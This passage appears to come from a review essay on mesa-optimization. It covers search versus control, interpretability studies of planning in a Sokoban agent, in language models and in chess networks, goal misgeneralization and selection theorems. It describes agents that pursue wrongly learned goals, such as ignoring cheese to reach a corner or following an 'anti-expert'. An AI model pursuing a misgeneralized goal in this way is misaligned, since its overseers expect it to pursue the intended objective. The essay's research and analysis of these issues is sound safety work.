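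Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that neither behavior nor mechanism provides an objective measure of goal-directedness. They first consider a behavioral measure that counts a mouse as directed toward cheese to the extent that "it is trying to get cheese" predicts its movements. If the maze contains no cheese, every path is equally good, and a mouse wandering at random looks the same as one doing its best. The measure avoids this problem by giving a score of zero for goals that a system can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond with the example of a mouse that will end up inside a black hole whichever way it turns. Whether it is seeking the black hole depends on how someone models its choices. Behavior also doesn't show how specific a goal is. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, much as the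 agent in the red-door mazes might have been seeking doors or red things.

Looking inside a system is also hard, because different systems can implement the same goal in very different ways. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system, as with a mouse that gets to the cheese by looking for something yellow. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, though, since the networks only sorted points into groups and didn't steer toward anything. Their examples are more convincing as a warning that any measurement depends on the observer's model. They accept that such measures can still be useful, and recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations.

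### Redrawing the line

Others agree that there is a real difference but define it differently. One reviewer of Demski's essay preferred to contrast internal optimization, which is search, with external optimization, a notion from Alex Flint. Flint defines an optimizing system as one that reliably moves toward a small set of target states from a wide range of starting points, even when disturbed. A thermostat and the room it heats fit this definition, but a bottle cap doesn't because it can't put spilled water back. The reviewer regarded internal optimization as a special case of external optimization, since a search moves a computer's memory toward a good answer. A commenter objected that a search through a faulty world model may not optimize anything outside the computer, and also mentioned programs that solve for the best answer algebraically, without moving toward it step by step.

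Another review proposed that selection and control have different "type signatures", a programming term for the kinds of inputs and outputs a procedure has. Selection chooses values for variables in a model, while control acts directly on the environment. A person acting as a selector can build a controller such as a thermostat, and reinforcement learning, which the review treats as control, can produce a selector. The difference in type complicates inner alignment because an inner system with no world model has no variables to compare with those in the outer objective, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the two objectives to match.

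Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (2026) changes the idea of a goal instead. A goal-model is like a world model, but it represents how an agent wants the world to be. Someone building a great cathedral may work toward a detailed ideal without being able to score every possible cathedral. Ngo compares this to Demski's rocket, which corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This kind of control works best close to the goal. A school student who wants to run a large company first has to choose between plans, so selection seems to form an outer loop around control. But Ngo suspects that people choose plans that fit their self-image and constantly adjust their lives to maintain it, which would put another control process outside the selection. One commenter replied that choosing a career is already control in Demski's sense, because the student can live out only one career.

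Douglas (2026), in *Optimisation*, distinguishes selective from predictive optimization. Bacteria become resistant to antibiotics selectively, because the susceptible ones die, while a hacker gets into a system predictively, by working out in advance what will succeed. Douglas's "selective" describes how a behavior came about, whereas Demski's "selection" describes a process that tries out options, so a chess program's search is selection for Demski but predictive for Douglas. Douglas also counts behavior as predictive if someone with foresight designed it. An engineer's thermostat is therefore predictive, while a network that learned to do the same thing by gradient descent would be selective. This makes the distinction of little use for classifying mechanisms, but it does help predict behavior in new situations. According to Douglas, predictive optimizers continue to pursue their goals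 as far as their world models allow, while selection produces things that generalize rather poorly.

### What the disagreement depends on

That is close to Mikulik's original argument, and whether search makes goals hold up in new situations is still the main point in dispute. The answer probably depends on what has changed. The thermostat handled the open window better than the heating program did. But if someone wired the thermostat to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would keep cooling a cold room, while a program that updated its model could adjust to the swap. A controller's goal can survive a change that its sensors detect and its usual corrections still fix.

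They also disagree about whether capable control needs search. One commenter on *On Goal-Models* described decision transformers, which learn to predict how games unfold. Given the condition that the player wins, the model makes the moves it predicts for such a game. It has no reward function and compares no plans, yet it plays decently with little computation. But it doesn't reliably choose the move most likely to win, because it predicts that its own later moves will resemble those in its training data. Fully correcting this would amount to searching through possible continuations. This suggests that a policy can become fairly capable without search but may need it to improve further. That would make the controllers that worried Demski possible, but it would also support Mikulik's doubts about them.

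Finally, they disagree about whether anyone could find the line between searching and steering without search in a real network. Demski's continuum suggests that many networks would fall in the middle. Still, some researchers think they have found clear cases of search. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* reports that one agent's planning strongly resembles a search from both ends of a problem at once, and Tucker, Gleave and Garriga-Alonso call a network that learned to plan "a mesa-optimizer model organism".

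## What has been found inside trained networks

The agent whose planning resembled a search from both ends plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. This agent's network is relevant to all three disagreements about search.

### How a Sokoban network builds a plan

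The agent learned by model-free reinforcement learning, which means it learned only from reward, without a built-in planner or model of the game. Its memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, each laid out like the board. The network updates this memory three times before every move.

*Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning*, by Thomas Bush and colleagues, counts an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read from the agent's memory at each square how the agent would next step onto that square and which way it would next push a box off it. Together, the readings formed routes from boxes to targets.

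To check that the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels with a short and a long way to the boxes. They edited the agent's memory to mark the short way as unused and the start of the long way as planned. The agent then took the long way in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer edited, compared with about 30% after random edits. Edits meant to make it push a box along a longer route worked in 56 to 81% of cases. When the agent had to wait five steps before moving, its plan improved while it waited. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, and consists mainly of examples in which the agent replaces an obvious but blocked route with a longer one.

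In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined the weights of another network of the same design. They found that 59 of the 96 channels hold the plan, and called these path channels. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means a box there will be pushed right. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

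The network starts by marking a short piece of path next to each box and each target. At each update, it extends these pieces by a few squares, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to run straight until something blocks it. Walls produce negative numbers in the path channels. The weights that extend a path also carry these numbers back along the path, which erases the last stretch and lets another branch grow from an earlier fork. Where two directions are active at the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains. When a path from a box meets one from a target, the network has a complete route.

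To test this account, Taufeeque and colleagues repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from the previous update, so that the network had to work from the current picture. The share of levels it solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by only 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%. Editing the channels for box and agent movement made the agent take a different move 88.1% of the time. When the researchers turned the negative numbers at a wall positive, the network stopped backtracking and planned a route through the wall.

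They found the same main mechanisms in four more networks trained from different starting weights. They couldn't interpret 21 of the channels or explain when the agent switches from one box to another.

### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. They argue that a search algorithm needs a representation of states, a model of where each action leads, a rule for what to explore next and a way of valuing the results, and they match each to something in the network. They make a good case that the network searches internally, as the 2019 definition requires. It explores routes that the agent never takes and drops some of them before the agent moves. Trying a route in memory takes only computation, which is typical of selection in Demski's sense.

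It is less clear that the network compares whole candidates. Simulated annealing scores each complete candidate independently, whereas the Sokoban network builds many pieces of path at once. In a level with two equally good routes, both briefly appear in full, but nothing scores either route as a whole. Possible directions compete at each square, and the numbers that represent a route also determine whether it is chosen. Unlike candidates in annealing, each route also weakens its rivals.

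The evidence for an explicit objective is the weakest part of the case. The agent loses 0.1 points of reward for every step and normally takes short routes, but the path channels don't seem to represent a route's length. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level with a 13-square route and a 7-square route, and initialized the network's memory with both partly drawn, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route. When they left the long route three squares short and the short route two, it chose the short one. So it takes whichever route connects first, which is normally the shorter one. The researchers see this as a learned value that differs harmlessly from the reward. It could also mean that no separate objective ranks the routes, and that the preference for short ones is a side effect of how paths grow.

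The 2019 definition, read strictly, therefore probably excludes the network. The narrower definition Demski considered in 2021, with an objective separate from the world model, fits better because this network has channels that mark the targets and weights that encode what each push does. Researchers understand this network unusually well but can still disagree about how to classify it, so better tools for looking inside networks won't settle the question without a more precise definition.

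Planning can also overlap with acting. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), a Sokoban agent with four layers starts out with more complete plans than one with two, but the smaller agent catches up over the next few moves. The smaller agent seems to keep planning while it plays. If so, it is still selecting a plan after it has started making moves that it may not be able to undo.

The network trained on 10×10 boards and could solve a winding level at 20×20, but it failed on a 30×30 version because the numbers in the path channels fade as a path gets longer. Multiplying the weights that update the memory by 1.2 let it solve the level even at 40×40. This gives some support to Mikulik's view that search helps a goal survive unfamiliar conditions, since the agent still pushed boxes to targets on boards larger than any it had trained on. But a learned search can also break down,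 in this case for a reason unrelated to the goal.

### Planning in language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) per forward pass, which is a single run through the network's layers. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) asked whether models plan ahead without writing the plan down. They counted a word as planned only if the model's representation of it caused the model both to produce that word later and to lead up to it with words that fit.

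In their simplest test, a model completes "Someone who handles financial records is" and has to choose "a" or "an" before it reaches "accountant". Of five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was needed, and the two smallest always chose "a". The larger models had internal features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five made it more likely in cases a model had got wrong.

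Rhyming couplets require planning over a longer distance. Hanna and Ameisen changed the features for the rhyme at the end of the first line, and the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. The models represented the sound they needed but mostly didn't choose earlier words to lead up to it. Earlier work had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku did so, so this may be a limit of the Qwen models.

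Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that information about the coming rhyme can be present without being used, so a probe alone can't show that a model has planned the rhyme. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, a probe could predict the rhyme from the network's state at the end of the first line. Replacing that state with one from a different couplet had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B, where it changed the rhyme at most 63% of the time. The other models still relied on the rhyming word itself.

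None of this shows a model comparing "accountant" with "bookkeeper". A model whose representation of a target influences its steps toward that target is more like Demski's missile than his chess program.

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can plan within one forward pass. Each problem has a starting point with several equally long branches, one of which ends at a target, and the model has to name the first point on that branch. Since the branches look alike near the start, the model has to trace connections along their full length to do better than guessing.

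Xu and colleagues trained each model on problems that all required the same number of steps, and gave it feedback only on the final answer. A small network trained from scratch learned to handle three steps, and GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to handle five. They couldn't train GPT-5.4, but it handled seven when given examples in the prompt, with its written reasoning switched off. Models that had learned on problems with fewer steps could beat guessing at up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never beat guessing.

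These results fit the 2019 paper's warning about half-built search algorithms. Xu and colleagues cite earlier work in which small networks managed at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. Networks can therefore carry out longer plans, but they may not learn the method unless easier problems lead up to it. The Sokoban agent had such help because it earned one point for each box it put on a target, as well as ten for finishing the level.

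When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the path backward from the target, the models solved 20-step problems after only 20 training updates. Whether search in written reasoning counts as internal depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The text is outside the weights, and a single forward pass doesn't contain it. But the model produces the text and reads it back before answering, much as the Sokoban network reads back its memory. The model can also write down a plan and reject it without committing to anything, as long as it hasn't acted. So it makes sense to treat the model and its working text as one system, and to call a search through written plans internal to it. The main practical difference between this and search within the network is that people can read the text.

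The twenty-step result isn't an example of such a search, because tracing one path back from the target takes many steps but doesn't require comparing plans. A model could write out several plans and choose between them, and its objective might then come from the user's request instead of its weights. The 2019 definition would allow this if the text counts as part of the system, but such an objective could change with every request.

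### Chess without a search program

Chess seems to offer the clearest cases of strong play without search. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) compares the same small network with and without a search program. It reports a rating of 3,251 when the program runs 100,000 searches per move, and 1,658 when the network plays alone. With that gap, the network alone would almost never beat the version with search.

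Other networks do much better alone. Google DeepMind's 2024 chess network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against humans. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that it scored only 2,299 in a tournament against other programs, and avoids calling such networks grandmasters. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela Chess Zero, which both use search, though these ratings come from a different pool of opponents.

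"Searchless" can be misleading here. The DeepMind network rates the position after each legal move, and the program plays the move with the best rating. It doesn't look further ahead, but it generates options, scores them and outputs the best, so in Demski's terms it selects. Leela's network can choose a move in one forward pass, but it learned by imitating the choices of a search program. Its weights therefore store some of the results of earlier searches, much like a circuit Demski had imagined.

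Leela's network also looks ahead internally. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) built on earlier evidence that the network represents future moves and uses them to choose the next one. They read off the move the network would have played at each of its 15 layers, and found 8,648 puzzles in which the correct move appeared partway through and then disappeared. The look-ahead was working normally, but later layers favored safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. In 97% of these puzzles, the network's evaluation was higher for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it chose. Steering the network away from safer moves recovered 71.7% of the solutions.

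These puzzles illustrate the failure Mikulik predicted, in which a system's evaluation doesn't connect properly to its decisions. They also suggest that a network with search-like machinery may not always act on what it finds.

In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) found that a Leela network's calculations for different candidate moves run largely in parallel. In one position where White could give checkmate immediately, the network gave the mating move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%, because it overestimated the importance of a defensive task. Calculating several moves in parallel looks somewhat like comparing candidates, but the network might just be recognizing several patterns at once.

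A chess network can play well without a search program attached, but it may still search internally. The large gain from adding a search program supports Mikulik's doubts about how well controllers can perform without search.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

*Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an early experiment in which agents learned to find cheese in mazes where it was always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, they ignored it and navigated competently to the corner. In another experiment, an agent had learned to visit spheres in the right order by following a red expert. It then followed an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order, despite signs that it was losing reward.

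*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines when training produces such failures by comparing two methods. The usual method maximizes average reward across many randomly generated levels, so an agent with the wrong goal can still do well if the levels that would expose the mistake are rare. The alternative minimizes worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between an agent's result and the best possible one. The paper proves that wrong goals can survive approximate training with the first method but not with the second. In grid worlds, the usual method did produce agents with wrong goals, and regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy.

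*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether knowing how an agent was trained is enough to predict what it will pursue in unfamiliar environments. It covers agents from more than 100 training procedures, each tested in over 250 such environments.

These studies define the failure by behavior, as Barnett recommended when he proposed the term "malign generalization", so researchers can study wrong goals without first deciding what counts as search. But the results can't show whether the agents searched, because an agent could reach the upper right corner by reflex or by planning. To test Mikulik's claim about search, researchers would have to compare agents known to search with agents known not to, after both had learned the same wrong goal.

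### What a capable agent has to represent

A theorem can rule out some mechanisms without anyone opening a network. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves that an agent with low average regret on a suitable range of prediction tasks must keep track of whatever it needs to make those predictions. Each task is a bet on whether something will happen if the agent carries out a given series of actions. Let m be the distance between the event's probability and one half, and let w be the agent's chance of betting on the less likely side. Its regret, as a fraction of the best possible chance of winning, is

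w · 4m/(1 + 2m)

If the event has a 90% chance of happening, m is 0.4 and the regret is about 0.89w. An agent with a regret of 0.05 on this bet therefore picks the wrong side only about 6% of the time.

Suppose a robot is in one of two corridors that look identical. Walking forward has a 90% chance of revealing a door in one corridor and a 10% chance in the other. If the robot's memory doesn't record which corridor it entered, it has to bet the same way in both, and its average regret will be about 0.44 however it bets. A robot that does better must remember something that distinguishes the corridors. Nayebi extends this argument to many bets at once. When the agent can see the full state of its environment, an observer can even recover an approximate model of what each action does from the agent's choices on a suitable set of longer tasks.

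This requires a world model in a fairly weak sense, but not search. In the bets about hidden states, the actions are already fixed, and the agent only has to say which outcome is more likely. It could do this with a formula, or with a table that gives the right bet for each state of its memory. Nayebi calls the results "selection theorems", which is Wentworth's term for theorems about the internal structure that training or evolution tends to favor. The term doesn't refer to Demski's selection processes.

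Given the theorem, a capable controller is more likely to resemble Demski's missile than a large collection of reflexes with no memory. A policy that handles many uncertain situations well will need to track things it can't currently see, whether or not it compares plans. But each task comes with a goal, so the theorem doesn't show whether a trained agent would have a goal of its own.
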